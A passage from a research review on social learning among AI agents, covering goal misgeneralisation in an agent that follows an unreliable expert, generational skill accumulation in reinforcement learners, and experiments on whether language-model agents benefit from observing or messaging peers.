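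Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A system learns from correct feedback and keeps its abilities in a new situation, but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck, which did much less damage than skilfully following a bad guide. They say the agent has the goal of following its partner because its behaviour in the test fits that goal and doesn't fit the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order. They don't claim that it has an inner desire to follow.

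The reward was not at fault, because the agent earned nothing for staying near the bot. But during training the bot always visited the spheres in the correct order, so an agent that only followed it would have gone to the same spheres as one that aimed only for correct visits.

| Situation | "Follow the other agent" | "Visit the right spheres" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert visible | Go where it goes | Go where it goes | Yes |
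| Expert hidden after showing the route | Repeat its route | Repeat its route | Yes |
| Anti-expert visible | Go where it goes | Stop following and experiment | No |

Reinforcement learning can favour one policy over another only if they earn different rewards, and these two never did. Penalties may even have made things worse. When a good expert is in view, a penalty usually means that the agent has strayed from the expert's route, so the best response is to follow more closely. An agent that learned this would also follow the anti-expert more closely when the anti-expert's mistakes led to penalties, which is exactly the wrong response. Shah and colleagues did not test this explanation.

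Nobody designed the agent to fail like this, which makes the result more convincing than one from a purpose-built example. But it comes from a single type of agent with an extreme kind of partner. Many of the paper's other examples were deliberately constructed, and Shah and colleagues point out that such examples provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

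### Would unreliable experts in training help?

The most direct remedy, which the agent's developers suggested, is to include some bad guides in training. This would separate the two goals. Suppose a share $q$ of partners are anti-experts and the agent has time for ten visits after the first sphere. An agent that always follows earns 10 with a good partner and −10 with a bad one. An agent that stops following and avoids the spheres after its first penalty earns 10 with a good partner and −1 with a bad one.

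| Share of bad partners | Follows blindly | Follows until penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 8 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 6 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 |

If every partner is reliable, training doesn't favour an agent that checks its partners over one that simply copies them. Including even a few unreliable partners gives the agent that checks an advantage. But if there are too many, a beginner that hasn't yet learned to check gains nothing by following, and may learn to ignore its partners altogether. Developers might therefore do better to start with reliable experts and add unreliable ones later. In Goal Cycle, imperfect experts made learning less reliable even though colours showed which agents were succeeding.

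Shah and colleagues tested the same principle in CoinRun rather than retraining the GoalCycle3D agent with bad partners. In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far right during training, the agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed halfway. Spreading the coins over just the last fifth of the level during training was enough to teach the agent to collect them wherever they were.

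Other agents can be unreliable in many more ways than a coin can be misplaced. An agent that has met only experts and anti-experts might learn to test a partner once and trust it for the rest of the episode. It would be unprepared for a partner that starts well and gets worse, or one that is wrong about only one thing. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with the remedy, because developers would have to anticipate every kind of variation that matters.

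Another option is for the agent to keep several policies that all fit the training data and ask a person when the policies disagree. "Follow the other agent" and "visit the right spheres" would disagree soon after the anti-expert's first mistake. But with enough different policies, some would disagree almost all the time, and the agent would keep stopping to ask.

An agent has to learn to use its own reward to judge whom to follow, or its designers have to build that in. Access to the reward isn't enough, since the GoalCycle3D agent already had it. Mirzaei and colleagues built this ability in, and their observer soon stopped following a bad guide. But their method depends on frequent rewards. Where rewards are sparse, an agent might follow a bad guide for a long time before getting any evidence against it.

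An agent may get no reward once it is in use. If nobody tells the office robot that a bottle went into the wrong bin, the robot can't use results to judge whether the colleague it watched was careful. It could look for agreement among several people, but that would be weak evidence if they had all learned by copying one another.

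## Can agents build on copied skills from one generation to the next?

Copying can bring everyone in a population up to the level of its best member, but it can't raise that level. If the most careful person in the office sorts 90 per cent of the rubbish correctly, a robot that copies that person perfectly will also get 90 per cent right, and so will a robot that copies the first robot. A robot could do somewhat better by copying one person's handling of glass and another's handling of paper, but it would soon run out of habits to combine. After that, the robots can improve only if one of them discovers something for itself and the next one sees it.

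Biologists call this process cumulative cultural evolution. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, list four requirements: an individual changes its behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements build up. A single improvement that spreads and then stays the same doesn't count. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs that researchers provide, but the habit never develops further. The observers that outperformed their experts in Goal Cycle went through the cycle only once, because no new observer learned from them.

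### Discovery against copying error

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, explains a simple model by Henrich in which each of $N$ newcomers copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short of the original by $\alpha$. But copies vary by an amount that depends on $\beta$, so a lucky one can be better than the original. The average skill changes in each generation by

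$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

With perfect copying, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero and skill never changes. With $\alpha = 2.5$ and $\beta = 1$, skill falls by 0.31 per generation in a population of five but rises by 0.38 in a population of ten, because the best of ten copies is usually better than the best of five.

Improvement in this model depends on fairly accurate copying, some source of new behaviour, and newcomers that can find the best example, even if they don't understand why it is good. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, laboratory chains of people have improved a design without accurately understanding why it worked, just by selectively copying successful solutions.

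### Tasks too long for one lifetime

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learners could accumulate skill by watching their predecessors. They used three tasks other than Goal Cycle, because an agent that knows the order in Goal Cycle can only keep repeating it, so later generations would have nothing to add.

- In Memory Sequence, an agent predicts a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, earning 1 for each correct digit and losing 1 for each wrong one.
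- In Goal Sequence, an agent on a 7 by 7 grid visits three types of goal in a hidden order that doesn't repeat. It sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells in front of it.
- In the travelling salesperson task, an agent tries to visit every city by a short route without knowing where all the cities are.

Each task had two versions. With in-context accumulation, the agents' weights are fixed and each generation learns within one episode. With in-weights accumulation, a generation lasts for a whole training run.

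The in-context version of Memory Sequence shows why more than one generation might help. It uses only three different digits, but a wrong answer ends the trial, and each agent gets four trials. A lone agent with perfect memory makes one mistake per position on average before it finds the right digit, so it would make about 24 mistakes while learning the whole sequence. In its fourth trial, it would still get only about three digits right.

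Cook and colleagues count accumulation as successful if

$$R_T(\pi_G) > R_{G \cdot T}(\pi_1)$$

Here $R_T(\pi_G)$ is the return of generation $G$ when each generation has $T$ steps of experience, and $R_{G \cdot T}(\pi_1)$ is the return of a single agent with all $G \cdot T$ steps. For example, with 100,000 steps per generation, the fifth generation would have to earn a higher return than a single agent trained for 500,000 steps.

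### Passing on knowledge with fixed weights

For in-context accumulation, agents first have to learn how to learn from others. They train beside an oracle, an expert that sees the full state.

1. The system generates a new task and clears the observer's memory.
2. The observer attempts the task in $K$ trials and keeps its memory from one trial to the next.
3. In trial $k$, counting from 0, the oracle is visible at each step with probability $1 - k/(K-1)$. With four trials, this is 100, 67, 33 and then 0 per cent.
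4. After the last trial, reinforcement learning updates the observer's weights using only the observer's own rewards.

The researchers then freeze the weights, remove the oracle and give the agents a task they have never seen.

1. The first generation starts with empty memories and watches an agent whose memory is also empty, so it has nothing useful to copy.
2. Its members go through their trials, seeing the other agent less and less. The system saves each member's memory just before the last trial.
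3. The member that does best in the last trial becomes the example for the next generation. The system restores its saved memory at the start of every trial, so it keeps repeating its final performance.
4. A new generation with empty memories watches that performance, explores for itself, and supplies the next example.

The new agents see only what their predecessor does with the saved memory, not the memory itself. Every generation has the same weights, so further training can't explain an improvement between generations.

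Performance rose over the generations in all three tasks. The researchers compared the accumulating agents with two sets of lone agents that had the same kind of memory. They trained one set on episodes as long as a single generation and the other on episodes as long as all the generations together. In Memory Sequence, the accumulating agents outperformed both sets and the imperfect oracles they had trained with. They also did significantly better than lone agents in Goal Sequence.

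In the travelling salesperson task, agents that learned across generations did considerably better than lone agents trained on short episodes. The lone agents trained on long episodes failed to learn, so there was no agent with equally long training to compare them with. The paper mostly plots its gains instead of giving figures. In one example from Cook and colleagues, the route shrank from 20.6 in generation 0 to 17.4 in generation 4 and 13.1 in generation 7, a fall of 36 per cent. This example must have more cities than the six-city problem they describe for in-context accumulation, or use a different scale, because six legs inside a square with sides of length 1 add up to at most 8.5.

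### Training each generation from scratch

In-weights accumulation needs no oracle and no earlier training.

1. Every member of a new generation starts with random weights.
2. It trains by ordinary reinforcement learning in an environment that also contains the previous generation, whose weights no longer change. The first generation has only an untrained network to watch.
3. At step $t$ of $T$, the previous generation is visible with probability $1 - t/(T-1)$, so the new agent sees it half the time at the midpoint and never at the end.
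4. When training ends, the new generation's weights are frozen and it becomes the one to watch.

Most of the experiments described so far relied on an expert that someone had programmed, trained or given hidden information. Here the first agent to be copied behaves at random, so all the skill has to develop within the chain of generations.

This version used larger tasks, with ten different digits in Memory Sequence and 24 cities in the travelling salesperson task. Each generation in Memory Sequence had five agents that trained for 100,000 steps each. After one generation of accumulation, these agents did better than a lone agent trained for as long as five generations. In Goal Sequence, the accumulating agents beat a lone agent with as much training as four steps of accumulation. In the travelling salesperson task, they took two generations to pass a lone agent with five generations' worth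 of training, and improved less after that.

Cook and colleagues attribute much of the lone agents' weakness to primacy bias, a network's tendency to settle too early on what it learned first. A new generation escapes this by starting with fresh weights. So the comparison between generations and lone agents combines two possible benefits, a fresh start and a predecessor to watch.

The researchers gave lone agents a partial fresh start by resetting the last two layers of their policy networks. That helped, and combining resets with accumulation worked better than either alone, so watching seems to add something that resets don't provide. But in the combined method, only the second generation started entirely from scratch. Later generations apparently kept their predecessor's weights that weren't reset, so they inherited skill directly as well as by watching.

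### How much watching is too much?

An agent needs to see its predecessor often enough to build on its skills, but not so often that it has little reason to explore. Cook and colleagues set this balance in advance with the falling probabilities. The final period without a predecessor also makes each agent competent alone, which is necessary for the next generation to learn from it.

The in-context agents also needed a reason to look for something better than what they saw. The researchers therefore corrupted some of the oracle's information, so it headed purposefully for the wrong place instead of moving erratically. In Memory Sequence, agents that trained with very accurate oracles accumulated less. Cook and colleagues think these agents relied too much on watching and never learned to explore well. Agents that trained with very inaccurate oracles also accumulated less, because they had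 not learned to use other agents.

In Goal Sequence, the best oracles were more accurate, though still imperfect. The researchers suggest that learning from others is harder there because an agent has to find another agent and keep up with it. Agents also tended to do slightly worse in the last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone. They remembered most of the sequence but still depended somewhat on seeing it.

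These results give some support to training with unreliable experts, which the GoalCycle3D agent never had. They don't show that the agents could handle an expert that was always wrong.

The agents also had help deciding whom to watch. In Goal Sequence, the researchers picked the best member of the previous generation for them. In Memory Sequence, observers saw the whole previous generation. The in-context version listed these predecessors in order of performance, a cue much like the colours in Goal Cycle. The order was initially meaningless to new networks in the in-weights version, so they had to learn which predecessor was worth copying.

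### Is a chain better than one long life?

The success criterion counts the experience of only one agent per generation. In the in-weights version of Memory Sequence, five agents trained in each generation and the next generation could watch all five, so the chain drew on five times as much experience as the criterion counts. Comparing the chain with the best of five lone agents would be a stricter test.

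The in-context agents also had the advantage of training beside an oracle with privileged information, which the lone agents lacked. This could make even the first generation better than a lone agent, but it doesn't explain why later generations improved on the first. That improvement is therefore stronger evidence of accumulation than outperforming lone agents.

*Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024) shows why the choice of comparison matters. It simulates homing pigeons using agents that do no reinforcement learning. Each agent chooses a heading by combining the rough direction of home, its companion's position, landmarks from its remembered route and its current heading. The agents fly in pairs, and after every 12 journeys a newcomer replaces the more experienced agent.

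Routes became more direct over five generations. Newcomers benefited from following an established route and also improved it. A newcomer has no remembered route, so it tends to stray towards home and pulls its companion slightly in that direction. When Dalmaijer removed either the attraction to the companion or the memory for routes, the improvement between generations almost disappeared.

With the settings that gave the most direct final routes, the chains ended with routes about 13 per cent longer than a straight line, compared with about 14 per cent for pairs that flew all 60 journeys together and about 16 per cent for the best lone agents. So a chain can improve in every generation and still finish barely ahead of agents that had the same amount of practice.

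### Where the gains stop

Dalmaijer's navigators can't do better than a straight line, and Cook and colleagues' tasks have limits too. Memory Sequence ends after 24 digits, and any set of cities has a shortest route. Mesoudi and Thornton note that experiments on accumulation in animals also involve a single trait with a fixed best value. Human technology is more open-ended, partly because inventions combine and create new uses for one another. The car, for instance, gave people a reason to develop better tyres.

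Improvement can also stop before a task's limit. When Mesoudi changed Henrich's model so that more complex skills were harder to acquire, skill levelled off. In Memory Sequence, if each generation forgot a quarter of the digits it saw and discovered three new ones, the chain would stop at 12 digits, where each generation would forget as many as it discovered. Mesoudi points to a similar pressure in science, where the most likely age for making a major discovery or invention rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, as training took longer.

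The experiments were also very small. Each Memory Sequence or travelling salesperson experiment took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while the best GoalCycle3D agent trained for more than 300 hours. The networks for these two tasks take an encoded action as input, so observers apparently saw which digit or city a predecessor chose and only had to choose the same one. Goal Sequence was the only task where they had to learn from another agent's movements through a shared space. Cook and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn when to watch and when to explore, instead of following a fixed schedule.

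### Little further evidence from agents that only watch

Very little work from 2025 and 2026 tests whether skills accumulate across generations of reinforcement learners that only watch one another. Keßler and colleagues studied a single step from expert to learner, with a built-in copying rule. Ye and colleagues found a cultural transmission score of about zero for a single step in their survival game, which would leave a second generation nothing to build on.

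*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) reports a minimal form of cumulative culture in which new agents inherit skills through copied policies rather than by watching. Small groups of agents learned to water a valuable plant, spread its seeds and remove weeds. In groups of more than about five, agents that ate the crop without tending it prevented farming from becoming established. The researchers then let any agent that earned enough reward produce a copy of itself with the same policy, and farming persisted as the population grew to its limit of 32.

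They call this copying social learning, but each new agent receives its parent's entire policy. The agents could see others nearby throughout, but this was not enough to sustain farming in the larger groups. Those groups had no established farmers to watch, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether farming could spread by observation.

Other recent systems pass on knowledge in words or files. The language-model agents in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) share solutions that their peers have checked, then train on them. Those in *AgentGarten* (2026) inherit written playbooks, and those in *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) can copy and revise one another's skills. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds on the work of Cook and colleagues but has a student model learn from feedback in conversation.

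*Language and Experience* (2025) comes closest to a chain of generations. In each of ten video games, there were ten generations of agents, and each agent played for two lives and then wrote advice for the next. The agents gradually came to understand most of the games better, but in two games later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Advice that described only one of the possible strategies could discourage later agents from trying another.

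## Do the results hold in open-ended games and among language-model agents?

Most of the experiments test one narrow skill, such as visiting goals in a hidden order. In an office or on a road, there are many tasks at once, and the nearest expert may be doing one the observer doesn't need. Researchers have recently tried two harder settings, a survival game with many kinds of task and groups of language models that can see one another's choices. Neither has yet produced clear evidence that agents become more skilled by watching.

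### A survival game with 22 achievements

Ye and colleagues built Multi-Agent Craftax, a grid game in the style of Minecraft. Each agent has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies and skeletons while it works through 22 achievements. Some, such as eating a cow, take no preparation, but to build a furnace the agent must first gather wood, place a crafting table, make a pickaxe at the table and use it to mine stone. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each achievement in an episode, and each point of health gained or lost changes the reward by 0.1. It sees only the 7 by 9 block of cells around it.

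The researchers first trained experts by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then put a beginner into a world with these experts and trained only the beginner. In one version the beginner could always see the experts, and in another only for the first 50 steps of each episode. In the control it never saw them, though it could still use anything they built. Every run had four agents and lasted 100 million steps, which takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

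Some beginners also trained with a prediction loss like the one from Goal Cycle. This version covered only the other players, because agents that also had to predict their own surroundings did worse. The table gives the average number of achievements per episode after training.

| What the beginner could see | Without the prediction loss | With the prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | Not reported |
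| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The experts averaged 15.84. Each beginner's average has an uncertainty of about 1.3 achievements, so the differences in the table could easily be chance. The cultural transmission score was −0.056 without the prediction loss and −0.010 with it, each with an uncertainty of about 0.08. (The caption to the paper's results swaps the two values, but the averages agree with the text.)

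In GoalCycle3D, CT compared runs of one network with fixed weights. Here it compares three agents trained separately, one for each condition. A positive score would have shown that training in sight of experts produces a better agent, but not whether an agent can pick up a behaviour within one episode. The scores also come from the end of training, so they would not reveal whether an observer learned faster at first before the others caught up.

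The prediction loss seemed to make the network represent other players. In one example, an agent about to move left predicted that another player would shift to the right in its view and would probably go left or down. Unlike in Goal Cycle, this wasn't enough to get observers to use the experts, so the agents must have lacked something else.

### How shared tables help without any copying

Ye and colleagues also trained four beginners together in a shared world, with no experts, and compared them with a beginner trained alone. Overall scores were similar, but the agents trained together were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal and placing a furnace.

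The researchers credit the tools that agents leave behind. An agent that finds another player's crafting table can make a pickaxe there, even if it has never gathered enough wood for a table of its own. Placing a table earns a reward only once per episode, so after the first one an agent has little reason to use wood on another when there is one nearby. Agents used their own table in less than 10 per cent of all table uses, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected if they had picked at random among four players' tables.

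None of this requires an agent to notice what others do. A table that was already part of the landscape could have helped in the same way. So this isn't learning by watching, though it might count as social learning in the broad sense that animal researchers use, because another agent's table lets the beginner practise with a pickaxe earlier. Ye and colleagues did not run a version in which agents could use only their own tables, so the explanation for the harder achievements is plausible but untested.

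### Why the experts may have made no difference

The experts were barely better than the beginners. If observers had caught up with them completely, CT would have been only

$$\frac{15.84 - 15.44}{15.84} \approx 0.025$$

which is less than a third of the uncertainty in the measurement. An observer can outperform its expert, as some did in Goal Cycle, but an experiment with so small a gap has little chance of detecting ordinary social learning. Better experts are possible. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier agent that reached about 90 per cent of the achievements in the single-player game after a billion steps. An observer that rose from 15.44 to that level would have a CT of about 0.22.

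The game also rewards each step along the chain to a furnace, so an agent that never watches others still gets regular feedback on what to do next. The game has no penalty like the one that discouraged guessing in Goal Cycle, and the experts had no hidden information to reveal.

Of the possible explanations, Ye and colleagues examine distance most closely. An observer can't learn from an expert it can't see, and the prediction loss carries information about other players only while they are in view. The researchers measured how often agents could see each other and found that the agents did not stay close on their own. A bonus for staying close taught agents to follow one another, but their achievements fell. The researchers suggest that following takes time away from exploring and collecting resources, and that current methods learn too little from what the agent sees to make up for the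 lost time.

The evidence for this is indirect. All the agents in the distance tests seem to have been beginners, so following others brought them close to players they could learn nothing from. Other changes to the rewards also affected both distance and achievements, so they don't show which caused the other. When agents could earn points by attacking each other, they moved apart and achieved less. When all four shared one reward, they stayed closer and also achieved less, probably because each agent found it harder to tell which of its own actions had earned the reward.

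All three explanations could be true at once. The null result is good evidence that methods from simpler games don't automatically carry over to this one, but much weaker evidence that agents couldn't learn from a far more skilled expert.

### Language models that can see their peers' rewards

Language models may learn more readily from other agents. They can read a description of what another agent did, so they don't need a long training run just to notice it, and they can reason about whether its choice is worth copying. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques tested whether self-interested language-model agents benefit from one another.

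Their first experiment adapts the tournament that Rendell and colleagues ran. Ten copies of a model each chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but individual rewards varied randomly. Before choosing, an agent could look at which option one peer had picked in the previous round and the reward that peer had received. Looking used up tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, instead of a whole round. An agent could write up to 4,096 tokens per round, including its reasoning about whom to observe and what to choose. Unused tokens expired, and an agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing.

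To check that peers were worth observing at all, the researchers first tried a simple algorithm in place of the language models. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, scores each option $a$ by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus that is larger for options it has seldom tried. In its usual form, the score is

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average payoff, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and $t$ is its total number of choices. Suppose an agent has tried one option 20 times for an average of 2.0 and another twice for an average of 1.8. The scores are 2.56 and 3.56, so it tries the less familiar option again.

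The social version applies the rule twice, first to choose a source of information (itself or one of its peers) and then, after adding what it learns to its estimates, to choose an option. Over 100 rounds, agents using the social version earned 25.7 more than agents using UCB alone ($p < 0.001$), mainly because they found good options sooner. The advantage persisted when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds and weakened when they changed every 10, although the algorithm was given the timing of each change.

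The language models showed no such advantage. The table compares groups that could observe peers with groups of the same model that couldn't. Figures after ± are standard errors, and a difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per round at equal token use | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | +0.14 ± 0.33 | −30% |
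| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −52% |

Of these nine differences, only the fall in GPT-OSS-20B's reward per token is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p < 0.01$). That model's loss at equal token use is significant at the 5 per cent level only without the correction.

Each condition had only eight runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. In total reward, Qwen3-14B gained 2.8 with a standard error of 20.3, and Ministral-3-14B gained 5.0 with a standard error of 27.1. Both results are compatible with a gain as large as the algorithm's 25.7. The results suggest that peers made GPT-OSS-20B less efficient, but their effect on the other two models is unknown.

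### Good copies, too little search

The agents failed because they stopped exploring, not because they copied bad choices. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent used an option it had learned about from a peer, that option was better than the best one it had found for itself in 93 per cent of the cases where the two could be compared. But once agents saw their peers doing well with certain options, they settled on those and stopped trying the rest, which is the problem Rogers described. Groups that could observe peers soon used far fewer of the 25 options than groups that couldn't.

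Some agents also thought for so long that they failed to make a choice. Qwen3-14B agents with peers completed a choice in only 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent for those without. Their total reward was still slightly higher, so they must have earned roughly 23 per cent more per completed round. Looking at peers may have led this model to better options, but the rounds it missed while deliberating cancelled most of the gain.

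The researchers tried to fix each problem and, to keep the comparison fair, made the same changes to the groups without peers. To stop agents from running out, they reserved half the token budget for the final choice. This raised Qwen3-14B's completion rate by 19.5 percentage points. To widen the search, they blocked observation in a random 15 per cent of turns and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS-20B agents then used a wider range of options.

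Both repairs worked as intended, but neither made agents with peers reliably better than agents without. Forced search raised the reward of Ministral-3-14B agents by 1.03 per round when they were alone, but by only 0.33 when they had peers. It also made them more likely to run out of tokens, especially with peers. Using peers well must therefore take more than reserving some tokens and exploring occasionally. The algorithm had a rule for weighing a peer's information against its own, and the models apparently had no equally good substitute.

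A narrower search doesn't always reduce reward in the short run. In a version with practically endless options, all three models made fewer discoveries of their own when they could observe peers. GPT-OSS-20B still earned 0.82 more per round (standard error 0.47) while payoffs were stable, but the difference almost vanished when payoffs changed.

Another of the paper's experiments shows how unequal access to options can exaggerate the benefit of having peers. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight written procedures. Those with peers could pick up better procedures from them, while lone agents had to keep the one they started with, and the agents with peers did better. Most of that advantage disappeared when lone agents could also choose any of the eight.

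### Frequent copying with little effect

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) found a similar loss of variety in a different game. Sixteen copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, had 15 rounds to search a 101-by-101 grid for the highest payoff, which was 100. Each agent saw every point that three neighbours had tried and the payoff at each.

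When they weren't told where to start, the agents picked the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so the first round gave an agent and its three neighbours the same single piece of information. Adding one sentence that told agents to start at a random point raised the average payoff by 9.4. The researchers suggest that the model didn't account for where the others would start, though it may simply tend to pick the middle of a grid.

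| Searchers | Share of choices close to a neighbour's last one | Correlation between copying and payoff | Games in which the group nearly found the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default start | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Search algorithms | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | Not comparable |

The ranges in the last column cover three levels of difficulty. People played on different landscapes in an earlier study, so only their copying is comparable. The search algorithms had the same information as the language models and copied about as often but did much better, so frequent copying is not a fault in itself. The algorithms used all the points they had seen to estimate the payoff at every point, and moved to a neighbour's position when that estimate justified it. In the language models, copying was much less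 closely related to success.

The measure of copying is rough because it also counts an agent that stays still while a neighbour is nearby. The experiment by He and colleagues also had no group of language models searching without neighbours, so it shows how the agents used social information but not whether it helped them.

### Copying written skills

Agents can find a better option in a bandit but can't improve one, so in the second half of *From Solo to Social Learning* they exchanged skill files, written instructions that a model reads before attempting a task. The tasks came from IFBench, a test in which every answer must obey several rules that a program can check. Groups of five agents had 49 rounds to revise their own skill, test it, leave it alone, or copy the skill a peer had just used, along with its training score. The researchers then measured accuracy on 200 questions that the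 agents had not trained on. They ran six groups in each condition, using GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

At equal token use, access to peers changed accuracy by 0.14 ± 0.35 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 ± 0.85 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference is significant. But peers did change how the agents learned. GLM-5.3-Flash copied in only 8 per cent of rounds, mostly early on, and averaged 1.3 points higher over the course of learning than agents without peers, which later caught up. A comparison at the end of training, like the one in Craftax, would have shown almost no difference.

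GPT-OSS-120B copied in 36 per cent of rounds and used about a third fewer tokens for learning. Part of the saving comes from the experiment's rules, because an agent that revised a skill had to test it on 100 examples, while a copied skill came with a score.

Because GLM-5.3-Flash had an early lead, the researchers tested whether a little copying near the start was the best policy. They gave every agent exactly four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 2.4 points higher on the spread-out schedule ($p < 0.01$), finishing 3.0 ± 1.1 points above agents without peers. Early in a run, peers have had little time to produce anything worth copying. With early copying, 21 per cent of the copied files were still the file every agent had started with, compared with 4 per cent on the spread-out schedule.

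Agents also revised skills that others had already revised, which is one feature of cumulative culture. By the end, 83 per cent of the skills in use in the GPT-OSS-120B groups, and 57 per cent in the GLM-5.3-Flash groups, had been through such a chain of revisions. The skills became less varied here too. All five skills in a GPT-OSS-120B group descended from a single early revision, whereas in groups without peers almost every agent had developed its own line of skills.

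A much simpler controller chose at random between copying a peer and having a program revise the agent's own skill. Agents with this controller used less than a quarter as many tokens as agents that relied on the program alone, and ended with similar accuracy. At equal token use, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 1.6 points higher with this controller than with the program alone. That difference was statistically significant on its own, but the researchers did not correct for their other comparisons. Choosing peers by their past scores was not clearly better than choosing them at random, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' scores nearly identical.

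These experiments gave agents more information than implicit social learning does. An agent that observed a peer received the peer's exact choice and reward, or a complete set of written instructions with a score, so it never had to infer from movements what the peer was doing or how well it was going. Any remaining difficulties are therefore unlikely to come from poor perception alone. However, the models were all fairly small or inexpensive, well short of the most capable models of 2026, and stronger models may judge better when to copy.

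### Stronger models that can talk to each other

Some frontier models (the most capable available) do make good use of one another when they can exchange messages. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave groups of five identical agents eight hidden mathematical functions to predict. Each agent could test only eight inputs per function. The instructions mentioned a shared message board but didn't tell the agents to use it or describe who else might be there.

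Perfect predictions scored 1, and always guessing the average scored about 0.5. With the board, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. The other ten models gained little or nothing. Three Claude models never posted, and a fourth, Fable 5.1, usually solved its tasks before posting a summary.

All five agents had the same functions, so together they could collect 40 observations of each instead of eight. In one run, Argon agents asked the others to delay their tests until they had a joint plan, then divided the work. Astra agents in the matching run shared results only after using most of their tests. For Sol and Astra, the benefit largely disappeared when each agent had 32 tests of its own, which fits the pattern that other agents help mainly when learning alone is hard.

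The agents asked for the data they wanted and sent one another observations, proposals and code. This communication removes most of the difficulty of learning only by watching, where an agent has just the information that others happen to reveal.

### Frontier models that can only watch

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing language models without messages between agents. They put groups of five agents in grid games with hidden rules and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each agent could see the others within view, but not their scores or the tools they held. It kept written notes from one trial to the next.

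In one of the games, apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and an agent scores only for apples it eats itself. To clean the river, it needs a tool that it makes by picking up two objects in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs do something useful, and each acts on a different kind of waste. The agents had five trials of 400 steps to discover the pairs, which stayed the same throughout.

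The stronger models used what they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 agents noticed what kind of cleaning the others were doing and picked tools that complemented it. A GPT-6 Sol agent recorded that one player was lightening the darkest waste, a second was lightening it further and a third was clearing what remained. It added, "Let them clean while I harvest." It had eaten 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any waste itself. In nearly every group, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents as the trials went on.

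Watching also taught some agents to give up a good strategy. In the other game, apples grow back only if enough of them remain on nearby trees. Claude Opus 5.5 agents at first waited for regrowth and kept the orchard alive much longer than other models did. From the third trial on, almost all the Opus agents noted that waiting wasn't worthwhile because others would take the apples anyway.

In these cases, agents learned what the others were likely to do and adjusted to it. Guo and colleagues did not set out to test whether any agent learned how to do something by watching. They counted a tool as known only once an agent had used it itself, and they had no agent play alone for comparison. They also tested each model on only three versions of each game.

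The cleaning game could be adapted to test whether a model learns by watching another player. A player's shots begin to work after it stops at the right two places, so an observer that saw those stops could, in principle, infer the recipe. Researchers could give one player all the recipes at the start, measure how soon the observer tried the right pairs, and compare that with how soon the same model tried them when it couldn't see the expert player. No one appears to have published such a test with frontier models by early December 2026.
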